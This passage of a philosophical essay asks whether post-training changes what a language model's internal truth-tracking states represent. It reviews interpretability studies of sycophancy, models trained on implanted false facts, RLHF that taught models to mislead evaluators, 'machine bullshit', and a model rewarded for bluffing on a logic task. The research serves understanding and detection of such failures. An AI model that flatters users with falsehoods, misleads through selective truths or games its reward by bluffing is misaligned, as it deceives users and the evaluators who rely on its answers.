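In *masking*, the state still influences the model's answer, but a later part of the network outweighs it. The earlier model that answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.65 when a user insists on it is an example. Masking and disuse can produce the same answers, but an experimenter could distinguish them by reversing the state, so that it favors Sydney as strongly as it used to favor Canberra. The probability of "Sydney" would then rise to about 0.97 if the state was masked, but would not change if it was in disuse. A masked state can keep its function even on the stricter rules if it still helps the model earn reward in other conversations, such as those in which nobody insists on Sydney.

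With an *added function*, the state still helps the model answer neutral questions but also does something new, such as helping it flatter. How the network is divided into parts matters here, because training might instead leave the old state unchanged and build a second one that tracks the raters' opinions. The new function would then belong to the second state. The two states may be hard to tell apart, because both can be patterns across the same neurons.

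### Why a flatterer may need an accurate map

The task of a whole system does not determine what each of its parts represents. So even if post-training rewards approval, the states inside the model need not represent what people approve of. A burglar who uses a town map to avoid the police station and a tourist who uses it to find the station both need the map to show the station in the right place.

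Suppose raters like agreement but check the model's explicit claims and penalize false ones. The model then does best by warmly confirming a user's true beliefs and responding to false ones with praise that avoids the error. If a user thinks Sydney is Australia's capital, for example, the model could praise the city's harbor. To do this, it must distinguish true beliefs from false ones. A less accurate map of capitals would make it worse at flattery, so training would favor keeping the map accurate. A cruder flatterer could repeat whatever the user said and might stop using its map.

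Shea uses a toy robot to distinguish a system's task from what its parts represent. The robot moves along a workbench to a charger. One internal register varies with the robot's position and another with the charger's location. A third varies with the distance between them and controls the wheels. The robot's task is to reach the charger, but no register represents reaching it. A register may vary with several quantities, and it represents the one that most directly explains how the robot succeeds. For example, if the bench is brightly lit at one end, the first register also varies with brightness. It still represents position, because brightness explains the robot's success only through its correlation with position.

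Shea's test could count against treating facts as the content of a model's states. If raters simply approve what they already believe, a state that tracks capitals earns approval only because their beliefs usually match the facts, so those beliefs explain the approval more directly. Williams similarly warns that a network's states may mirror a structure in the world only because both correspond to a third structure that better explains the network's behavior. When raters look things up, however, their verdict depends on what they find rather than on their prior beliefs. Post-training therefore gives a stronger reason to attribute factual content when raters or programs check the answers than when raters rely on memory.

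### Whether content follows the part that uses a state

Someone who accepts all this could still argue that post-training changes a state's content indirectly. On Millikan's theory, as in the case of the frog, a state's content depends on what its *consumer*, the mechanism that uses it, needs in order to do its job. In a language model, a state's consumers are later parts of the network, and post-training can change them without altering the state.

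Suppose post-training builds a consumer that turns the state into answers for raters who never check the facts. This consumer works properly when the state matches what the raters believe. If they believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a state that still indicates Canberra causes its new consumer to fail, even though the state has not changed and Canberra is the capital. The state's content would have changed from "Canberra is the capital" to something like "raters believe Canberra is the capital".

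The argument works for this consumer, but a new consumer does not always give the state new content. The careful flatterer's consumer is also new, and it needs the state to match the facts. To apply Millikan's theory, we have to know what the consumer needs, not just that training has changed it.

A state in a language model may also have many consumers. The state that tracks capitals might help the model answer neutral questions, translate news reports, plan trips and flatter. If only flattery depends on the state matching raters' beliefs, one could say that the state has two contents, or that its content is whatever explains the success of most of its uses. The second view would favor saying that the state represents the actual capitals. Similarly, a gardener may use a thermometer to predict frost and an ice cream seller may use it to predict sales, but it measures temperature for both.

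The argument doesn't work on Neander's theory. For Neander, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain, a perceptual state represents the feature of the environment that it has the function of responding to. If we extend this to language models, a state's content depends on what produces the state, not on what uses it. New consumers don't change the content as long as earlier parts of the network still produce the state in the same way and it keeps the function of responding to the same thing. So people who agree that training creates functions can still disagree about whether post-training has changed a state's content, depending on whether they think content is determined by what produces the state or by what uses it.

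### The objection from present use

The deployment functions proposed in the conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* would make most of these distinctions unnecessary. Under this proposal, the frozen state, the unchanged state and the newly reinforced state all have the same function if they help a chatbot answer factual questions today.

According to the abstract, historical theories allow parts to malfunction and states to misrepresent, but they don't help with researchers' practical aims, such as predicting a model's failures. The philosopher Rosa Cao raises a related concern that historical theories in general fit poorly with how psychologists and neuroscientists attribute representations.

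One historical reply is that the proposal is circular. Garson points out that a theory can't explain mental representation by functions that depend on people's intentions, because intentions are themselves mental representations. This is a good reason not to explain human thought by deployment functions, but it doesn't rule them out for chatbots. People's intentions could get their content in some other way, and the machines they use could then get theirs from those intentions.

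A better reply is that a historical theory can account for some malfunctions that a theory based on current contribution can't. Suppose that just before a chatbot's release, a faulty final update scrambles the state that tracks capitals. Nobody has used this version of the model, and the state now contributes nothing to its answers. If a part's function is whatever it does to contribute, this state has no function. The chatbot fails when it gets capitals wrong, but we can't say that the state is failing, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. On a historical theory, we can call the state broken, because training had favored it for tracking capitals.

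The abstract says that a part malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution". But a malfunctioning part no longer makes that contribution, so some other fact must determine which contribution is characteristic of it. This could be what the state did before the faulty update, what the same state does in other copies of the model, or the effect that led training to keep it. The first and third are facts about history. The second also depends on history if the copies count as the same model because they come from the same training run.

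This does not show that the standard must come from *training* history, because a record of successful use could supply it for a model that has been in service for some time. The scrambled state would then count as broken because it used to help people. That would bring deployment functions close to the second half of Schwartz's account, which requires recent usefulness. The remaining dispute is over the first half, which requires that selection once favored the state for the same effect. Under this requirement, a state can be useful every day without that use being its function, just as holding up glasses is not a function of the nose. Dropping the requirement would give a function to a state that helps users by pure luck, as soon as it helps them.

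## Comparing a model's internal states before and after post-training

Researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version to find out whether post-training changed an internal state, left it unchanged, or stopped it from affecting the model's answers. Because the post-trained model started from the base model's weights, researchers can look for the same state in both, or copy a state from one into the other while it runs.

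### Toxic features that survived preference training

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, an early comparison of this kind, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and used it to find weight vectors that made swearwords and insults more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations lowered the average toxicity of its output from 0.453 to 0.305.

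The researchers then applied direct preference optimization to GPT-2 medium, using pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Many tiny adjustments across the layers had shifted the network's activity so that it triggered those vectors less. The researchers could undo the training by reactivating the vectors, which suggests disuse more than overwriting. The experiment showed that preference training can change what a model says while leaving the earlier mechanism in place, although GPT-2 medium is tiny by current standards and a toxic vector is not a state that tracks facts.

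### Where two model families store facts

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) examines factual knowledge in two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. It compares each base model with the developer's finished "Instruct" model and with a version given only supervised fine-tuning. Other teams trained the supervised-only versions, so they are not intermediate stages of the Instruct models' training, and the study therefore can't isolate what preference optimization adds.

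The test statements were simple claims about which country a city is in, which of two numbers is larger and what a Spanish word means, and included some negated versions. Post-training data might not resemble these, so the team also took 100 facts from a fine-tuning dataset and made a false version of each.

To find where a model stores a fact, Du and colleagues ran it three times:

1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its state at every layer and every token.
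2. It reads a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. It reads the false statement again, but the researchers replace one state with the matching state from the true statement.

Each prompt includes four worked examples and asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE". If replacing the internal state at one place moves the answer toward "TRUE", that place carries information about the fact. Repeating this for every place and averaging over many pairs of statements shows that replacements affect the answer at the subject, the object and the last token.

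The maps barely differ between versions of a model. Across seven datasets, the Llama base model's map had a correlation of 0.981 to 0.998 with the Instruct model's and 0.979 to 0.998 with the fine-tuned model's. The Mistral correlations were all 0.968 or higher, except for a correlation of −0.08 for the fine-tuned model on negated Spanish statements. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so the method could not locate anything.

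These correlations are probably a little too high. Before comparing two maps, the team set all values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, so the maps agree partly because they have zeros in the same places. Individual points differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the important locations were the same.

Two models could store different things in the same place, so Du and colleagues also copied states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always moved the post-trained model's answer toward "TRUE", as its own states would. States from the post-trained model often failed to do this in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts usable and also develops new ones.

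The post-trained model can use internal states taken from the base model, which is evidence against the idea that post-training replaces the model's whole way of encoding facts. But the post-trained model may be able to use these states without still producing similar ones itself.

### The direction of truth

Du and colleagues next looked for a single pattern that separates true statements from false ones. A state is a long list of numbers, so one can average the states for many true statements, do the same for false ones, and subtract:

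t = (1/n₁) Σ h(s) over true statements − (1/n₀) Σ h(s) over false statements

Here h(s) is the model's state at the last token of statement s, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of true and false statements. The result, t, is the model's *truth direction*. If each state had only two numbers, and the states averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, t would be (2, 0).

*Cosine similarity* is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The directions from the base, fine-tuned and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity. The team then tested whether the base model's direction worked as well in the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own.

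One test used t as a probe, estimating the probability that a statement is true as σ(h(s) · t), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The other test added t to the model's states to change its answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE", or subtracted t to do the reverse. The effect is the change in the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", as a fraction of the largest possible change. For example, if adding t raises this difference from −0.8 to 0.82 on false statements, the change is 1.62 out of a possible 1.8, so the effect is 0.9. Both tests computed t from five datasets and used statements from a sixth.

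| Test statements (Llama Instruct) | Probe accuracy, own direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, own direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animals | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
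| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction works about as well as the Instruct model's own, and sometimes better. The Mistral results are similar.

The method doesn't always find this much similarity, and the same team found much less of it for refusal. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its states cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction instead only cut it to 95%. Post-training rewards refusals that pretraining does little to encourage.

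The truth results show that a pattern separating true from false statements survives post-training and can still influence answers, but not that the pattern has kept its function. Training may have preserved the pattern because it was accurate, or the pattern may have survived only because training penalized departures from the reference model. The pattern could have the same direction in both cases, but they differ under Godfrey-Smith's rule.

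Cosine similarity is also a weak measure by itself. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on different kinds of truth and tested whether the similarity between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation, while a version that gives more weight to the directions in which the states vary more explained 98%. The probe and steering tests are therefore better evidence than the similarity of the directions.

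### Separating fine-tuning from preference optimization

Some developers release a saved copy, or *checkpoint*, of their model after every training stage. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used such checkpoints from three of six families of models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to judge whether statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes trained on the models' internal states could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered as if this information weren't there, but post-training corrected their answers.

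To locate the repair, Laubrock copied states between the two versions of a model, either at the words of the statement or at the words after it, which lead up to the answer. From about the middle of the network onward, the repair was in the states at the words after the statement. In earlier layers, the states at the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models Laubrock examined this way. Post-training had therefore mostly made the model use an existing state in a new way, but it had also changed the state itself.

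Post-training can also make a model's answers worse while the information stays available. When Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training lowered the answers' sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. Sensitivity is 0 when a model guesses and negative when it tends to reverse the two. In the Apertus model, sensitivity on textbook summaries fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed over the next three stages. Most of the other declines also came during fine-tuning, though in one version of OLMo 3, sensitivity on short chat messages fell only at the preference stage.

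Laubrock then fine-tuned a base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of who had written a news article. The added judgments improved the model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages. The results of probes on the model's internal states for the texts changed little. So a small amount of training can change how a model uses a state without changing the state much.

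Other studies that follow models through the stages mostly agree that fine-tuning makes the largest difference:

- *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested whether the job of the person who posts a claim sways a model that checks it. Probes could read the job at every stage. In the base model it swayed the verdict one way, and from supervised fine-tuning on it swayed it the other way. Preference optimization then strengthened the internal effect, from 0.005 to 0.009, but the effect on the verdicts stayed at about 0.010.
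- *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 recalls information from its prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 to 58 at fine-tuning, then to 49 at preference optimization and 48 in the final model. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% at fine-tuning and then leveled off.
- *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved internal structures farther from the base model than reinforcement learning did. It suggests that direct preference optimization often changes behavior while keeping more of the inherited structure.

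Fine-tuning may cause the largest change only because it usually comes first in post-training and turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. Any stage that did this might have the same effect. Fine-tuning may also improve probe accuracy by making an existing representation easier to read rather than by creating a new one, as *Decodable In-Context State* acknowledges.

Prompt format can also make the comparison misleading. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers around each turn. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) warns that part of the large shift it measured in one chat model may have arisen because the model received plain text without those markers. Laubrock avoided this problem in the main comparisons by giving both versions the same plain prompt, although that format is less natural for the chat model.

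### When the pleasing answer is false

Hardly any of these comparisons involve a conflict between what is true and what earns approval. Post-training doesn't reward a model for saying that Paris is outside France, so there is little reason to expect it to change the truth direction for statements like those Du and colleagues used.

Ying and colleagues studied a case where the two conflict. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. They then tested whether probes trained on ordinary true and false statements could detect these lies. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random honest case above a random dishonest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

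The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters, and 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Post-training had moved the models' internal representations of sycophantic lies away from those of other falsehoods. Results were similar in Qwen models.

The finding that post-training preserves the truth direction may hold for plain facts but not for answers that please the user. However, the probes read the model's states while it was answering, so they might have picked up a change in how the model represents agreeing with someone, even if its representation of the underlying fact stayed the same. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together still worked well on sycophancy, so the information had not disappeared.

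Although probes can use that general direction across the most kinds of truth, the model may not use it to produce its answers. Steering along it slightly worsened performance, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers.

### What a truth probe reads

A probe learns whatever separates the examples researchers label true from those they label false. Researchers need undisputed examples, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* points out that other properties coincide with truth on such examples, like "believed by most Westerners" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe for either property would score as well as a probe for truth.

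The paper proposes four standards for a state that represents what a model believes. A probe's readings of the state should be accurate, the readings should be coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, the same method should work across subjects, and the model should use the state. Some early probes failed the coherence standard. On one set of common facts, their accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated statements.

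Du and colleagues' truth direction meets these standards fairly well, since it is accurate, works on new subjects and can be used to change the model's answers. But a direction that tracked common opinion could meet them too, because most people's opinions about cities and animals are correct, and few people believe the negation of a common belief. To distinguish truth from common opinion, a dataset would need statements that are true but widely disbelieved, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" in a population that thinks it is.

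Ying and colleagues tested whether probes track truth or what a user expects by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. A false statement then met the user's expectation, and a true one counted as the lie. A probe that tracked truth would get nearly every case backward and score close to 0, while one that tracked whether the model was meeting expectations would score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

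A probe can also detect information that comes directly from the prompt's wording. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies distinguished human from AI chat messages at least as well as most of the probes. The probes' success therefore did not show that the models had inferred whether a human or an AI wrote the messages.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much a probe's classifications depend on how researchers define truth. They tested sixteen base and chat models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, they included fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and ones with invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They first trained a probe to separate true statements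 from everything else. Then they moved one of the other groups into the "true" category, retrained the probe on the same internal states and counted how many of its classifications changed.

Counting the invented statements as true changed about 5% of the verdicts for cities, 12% for medicines and 41% for word meanings. Counting the fictional statements as true changed at most about 8%. Truth directions tended to rotate somewhat more in chat models than in base models.

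Dies and colleagues see this as a weakness in how the models represent truth, but it could also be a result of how the probes work. The states for invented statements lie close to those for true and false ones, so a straight boundary must turn sharply to put the invented ones on the "true" side. Fictional statements lie far away, so the boundary can include them with less turning. Under either explanation, the truth direction a probe finds depends partly on which other statements a researcher contrasts with the true ones. If two versions of a model have similar directions, they separate the researcher's groups of statements in a similar way, but that separation may not exactly match the one between truth and falsehood.

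### Williams's intervention test

Williams proposes an experiment to compare the rival interpretations directly, building on evidence that some answers depend on relations between states. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model could get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a certain vector, and that adding the same vector to the state for "China" led to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so adding a vector is not the whole mechanism.

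The relations between a model's internal states might match the real pairs of countries and capitals, or only the pairs of words that often occur together. Williams suggests adjusting the states in a chosen layer to fit one of these structures more closely, then doing the same for the other. For Australia, one adjustment would strengthen the link with Canberra, and the other would strengthen the link with Sydney. The model relies on whichever match improves its success more when strengthened, and weakening that match should also reduce its success more.

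Williams's test seems more informative for a base model, where success means predicting likely text, than for a model that raters trained for accuracy, where success means giving true answers. If strengthening the link with Canberra improved the base model's predictions of ordinary text more than strengthening the link with Sydney did, this would be good evidence of a fact-tracking step, because the score is not defined in terms of truth. In a post-trained model, pushing almost any state that influences the answer toward "Canberra" should make the answer more accurate, whatever that state tracked before. A fair test would also need to include an adjustment toward what the raters believe.

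The test also cannot show which training stage determines content, because researchers must answer that question before they can choose a score. The two identical models in Lucky Pre-Training would respond in the same way to every adjustment, but Williams would score them differently.

*More than Correlation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2023) reports a partial version of this test. It builds on *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), which found that simple probes could read the locations of places from the states of Llama-2 models. Chen and colleagues trained similar probes on two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then had GPT-Neo complete sentences that named a city and ended with "is located in the country of". In the twelfth layer, they nudged the city's state 80 times, either toward or away from the state that the probe associated with the city's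 true coordinates.

Moving the states toward the true coordinates raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away reduced it to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model was already using the spatial information about as well as it could. Alternatively, 80 steps in the wrong direction may have pushed the states so far from their normal range that later layers could not use them for anything. In a related test, random noise did no such harm to a separate classifier that read the country from the model's last layer, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

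Williams identifies two gaps between this experiment and the proposed one. First, Chen and colleagues scored answers for correctness, although neither model was trained on human feedback, so by Williams's criterion they should have measured how likely the answers were as text. This may matter little here, because the right country is usually also the most likely next word. Second, and more seriously, they adjusted the states only toward and away from real geography, never toward patterns of word use. Texts often mention neighboring cities together, so moving Tokyo's state closer to its true coordinates might also make it fit those patterns better.

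## Experiments that train models toward false or approved answers

Training a model on something false is the most direct way to find out what happens to a truth-tracking state when training works against the truth. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They measured *belief depth*, or how far an implanted claim behaves like a fact the model learned in pretraining.

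### Implanting a false fact

The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent events that the data covered, such as a golfer's move to a new league. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, for instance that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, for instance that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

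The team compared three methods of implanting them:

- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 persuasive descriptions of a world in which the claim was true, and the team put the most effective one at the start of each conversation.
- Editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to connect a subject with a new object, such as the baking temperature of cakes with 450°F instead of 350°F.
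- *Synthetic document finetuning*. The team trained the model on 40,000 machine-written articles, textbook passages and other texts that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The document method uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, so it rewards likely text and not approval.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the claims generalized by giving the models tasks that depended indirectly on the claims. A model given the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Edited models mostly did not rely on the false claim. Prompted and document-trained models usually did, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious.

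The team then challenged the models by telling them that they had recently been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asking them to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was egregious, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Reasoning for longer hardly helped the models reject the claim. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, the model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

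Implanting a claim usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The best predictor of success was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer, which accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests.

### What probes found after the training

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied them to the implanted claims. In document-trained models, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false, except for the most egregious claims. The results were similar in prompted models, even though those models stopped asserting the claims under pressure. So this kind of probe can't distinguish a claim that a model will keep asserting under pressure from one that it won't.

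A stricter test searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. The team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the last, repeating this for each subject. The false claims that escaped detection were the most plausible ones:

| Kind of false claim | Under challenge, after document training | In the stricter probe test |
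|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data | Mostly kept | All escaped detection |
| Event within the training data | Mostly kept | Three of five escaped |
| Subtle | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Egregious | Often given up | Detected |

The three claims in the second row that escaped detection are the best evidence that training can rewrite a truth-tracking state, because the model had presumably learned the real events in pretraining. It had no record of later events for training to rewrite. Detection is weaker evidence that a model disbelieves a claim, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up traces of this.

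For egregiously false claims, the old internal state sometimes survived alongside the new one. The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This fits masking better than overwriting, since the correct law still affected some answers.

The effect of training on false claims also depends on how the training presents them. Warnings at the top of each document that its contents were false made little difference, except for egregious claims. But when the team trained a model on conversations with instructions saying that the claims were false and that it must pretend they were true, the model did not hold the claims once the instructions were removed. Conversations without such instructions implanted claims about as well as documents did, provided the team trained on both sides of the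 exchange. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model trained to pretend learned a role without changing its usual answers, a possibility that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) investigates for personas. Training a model to say something false therefore does not necessarily change the internal state that tracks the truth.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained each model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document came after a statement of its false fact, which was placed in a marked slot in the prompt. They then put new false facts in the slot. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B acted on the new fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. At the learning rate they chose, the model did not adopt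 the false fact when the slot was empty, so the training had taught it to respond to the slot without overwriting what it had learned in pretraining.

They also used a "Jacobian lens", which translates activity in the middle layers into words, to count how often words like "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact in the slot, but in the trained model they appeared about as often for false facts as for true ones.

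Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the false fact and never mentioned its source. The model mentioned the source less often, but they warn that it might have learned only not to mention it. When training rewards a model for appearing to believe something, its behavior becomes a poor measure of whether it does.

### A false belief or a changed content

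Suppose a model has learned the false baking temperature, with an internal state that marks "cakes bake at 450°F" as true, and uses that temperature in its recipes. The state's function may still be to track the real baking temperature, in which case the state is wrong. Or its content may have changed to something like "the documents give 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes", which is accurate.

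The argument for a false belief is that a function belongs to a kind of state, not to each instance separately, as with the vervet monkeys' false alarms. If pretraining gave the model a general way of marking claims as true, with the function of tracking the facts, then the new documents changed the mark on one claim. Similarly, a forged page in an encyclopedia misinforms people because they use it like the other pages. The oven code and the maintenance budgets are evidence that later parts of the model also use the incorrect mark like correct ones.

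A theory that allows for error has to allow that training can make a state respond to a falsehood without changing the state's content. Otherwise, bad training could never give a model a false belief, and the disjunction problem would return.

The content of this mark may have changed, because the training behind it rewarded agreement with the documents, whatever the real temperature was. The strength of this argument depends on how we divide the network into parts. Slocum and colleagues froze the original weights and trained a small set of added ones. If we treat the added weights as a separate trait, that trait was selected only for predicting the false documents and the web pages mixed in with them, not for tracking baking temperatures. If the trait is the whole mechanism that marks claims as true, pretraining did select it for tracking facts, and it presumably remained useful for predicting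 the web pages. It then keeps its function under Schwartz's rule but not under Godfrey-Smith's, like any frozen state that is still useful.

I find the second division more natural for an isolated falsehood, because the added weights affect recipes only through the rest of the network. It becomes less natural as the number of falsehoods grows. If training made the whole mechanism follow the documents wherever they differed from the facts, the old function would explain little.

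### When training rewards approval

Training on implanted documents makes a falsehood likely, whereas preference optimization can reward a falsehood because evaluators approve of it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early study of how accuracy and approval diverge. It attributes misleading answers to an imperfect training reward, which taught models to exploit evaluators' weaknesses and persuade them even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this reward did not encourage the model to improve its explanations, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

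In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training for user satisfaction changes the relation between what a model says and the information it has. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech by someone indifferent to whether it is true. In the main experiment, a model advised shoppers who wanted a product with a certain feature. The model's instructions indicated that the cheapest product had the feature, indicated that it lacked the feature, or gave no information either way. A second model then judged what the first had claimed.

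| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The statistical association between the facts and the claims, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

To find out whether the model had become confused or merely careless, Liang and colleagues compared its claims with its "internal belief", the probability it gave to a statement being true when they asked in a multiple-choice format. Their *Bullshit Index* is

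BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. A model that always claims what it considers likely has an index near 0. So does a consistent liar, because its claims still depend on what it considers likely. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the probabilities. Training raised the index by 0.285, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly became less committed to reporting the truth, not less able to recognize it.

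This supports the view that training left the truth-related information in place but weakened its influence on the answers. However, a multiple-choice probability is also an output, not a measurement of internal activity. The prompt also contained the fact at issue, so the experiment provides little evidence about states that pretraining created to track the world.

Another of the paper's results fits a different outcome, in which the model still uses the information but for a new purpose. After training, the model made more statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. The estimated harm of these statements to the quality of shoppers' decisions also rose, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. A model that selects truths to mislead needs to distinguish them from falsehoods. But a model could also produce such statements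 by copying the style of advertisements, and the study did not test which mechanism was responsible.

### Bluffing on a logic task

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) examined a model's internal activity before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded false answers. A program, not raters, assigned the reward. The model received some facts and rules and had to say whether a goal followed from them. Answering "underivable" earned it r points only if it also correctly listed everything that did follow, while answering "derivable" earned it b points even without a proof.

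If an honest "underivable" earns r points when the model's list is correct, and lists are correct with probability p, honesty earns pr points on average. A bluff always earns b points. In one version of the task, p started at 0.77, so if both rewards were 1 point, honesty would average 0.77 points and bluffing would earn 1. Bottman and Oblomkov found that models stayed honest when pr/b was above 1 and usually stopped being honest when it was well below 1. When the ratio was near 1, some models improved their lists fast enough to become honest again.

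They trained a probe on the model's activity before reinforcement learning and kept it unchanged afterward. In ten models whose honesty had collapsed, derivable goals still generally scored higher on this probe than underivable ones, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But the underivable goals' scores had risen so much that the probe, at its original cutoff, classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable.

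Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represented the truth but no longer output it. The ranking supports this, but the shift in the scores needs an explanation. A thermometer whose scale has shifted by ten degrees still ranks days from cold to warm, even though every reading is false. Similarly, the models' internal states might still have the function of tracking derivability but misrepresent most underivable goals.

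A simpler explanation is that the probe's score had always reflected both the right answer and the answer the model was about to give. These usually coincided before the reinforcement learning, so the probe could have relied on both. Once the model nearly always answered "derivable", the part of the score that reflected its upcoming answer would have risen, while the part that reflected the truth still separated the cases. The state that tracks the truth need not have changed. A probe trained on cases where the right answer and the model's answer differ could test this.

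The shift was reversible. The original probe, with its original cutoff, was right 91% to 99.6% of the time in models that lost their honesty and then regained it, and in models that never lost it. This is further evidence that the training had not destroyed the distinction.

A model's answers can differ from what a probe finds without the model concealing anything. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes models that ranked valid conclusions above sabotaged ones but had a badly placed threshold for calling a conclusion valid. Four worked examples in the prompt reduced the threshold's error from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and accuracy recovered to about 82%. The ranking stayed largely the same, so the truth-related information had survived and the later step that turned it into an answer was miscalibrated.

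### Where a user's opinion displaces the right answer

Other researchers have traced what happens inside a model when it agrees with a user who is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes this from agreeing with a user who is right and from praising the user. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, it counts only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

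Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then converted the activity at each layer into scores for the four options. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores with and without the opinion were similar in the first ten layers and separated between about layers 16 and 19. In those later layers, the model developed a preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but when it did, the preference moved toward the user's answer and a strong preference for the correct one never formed.

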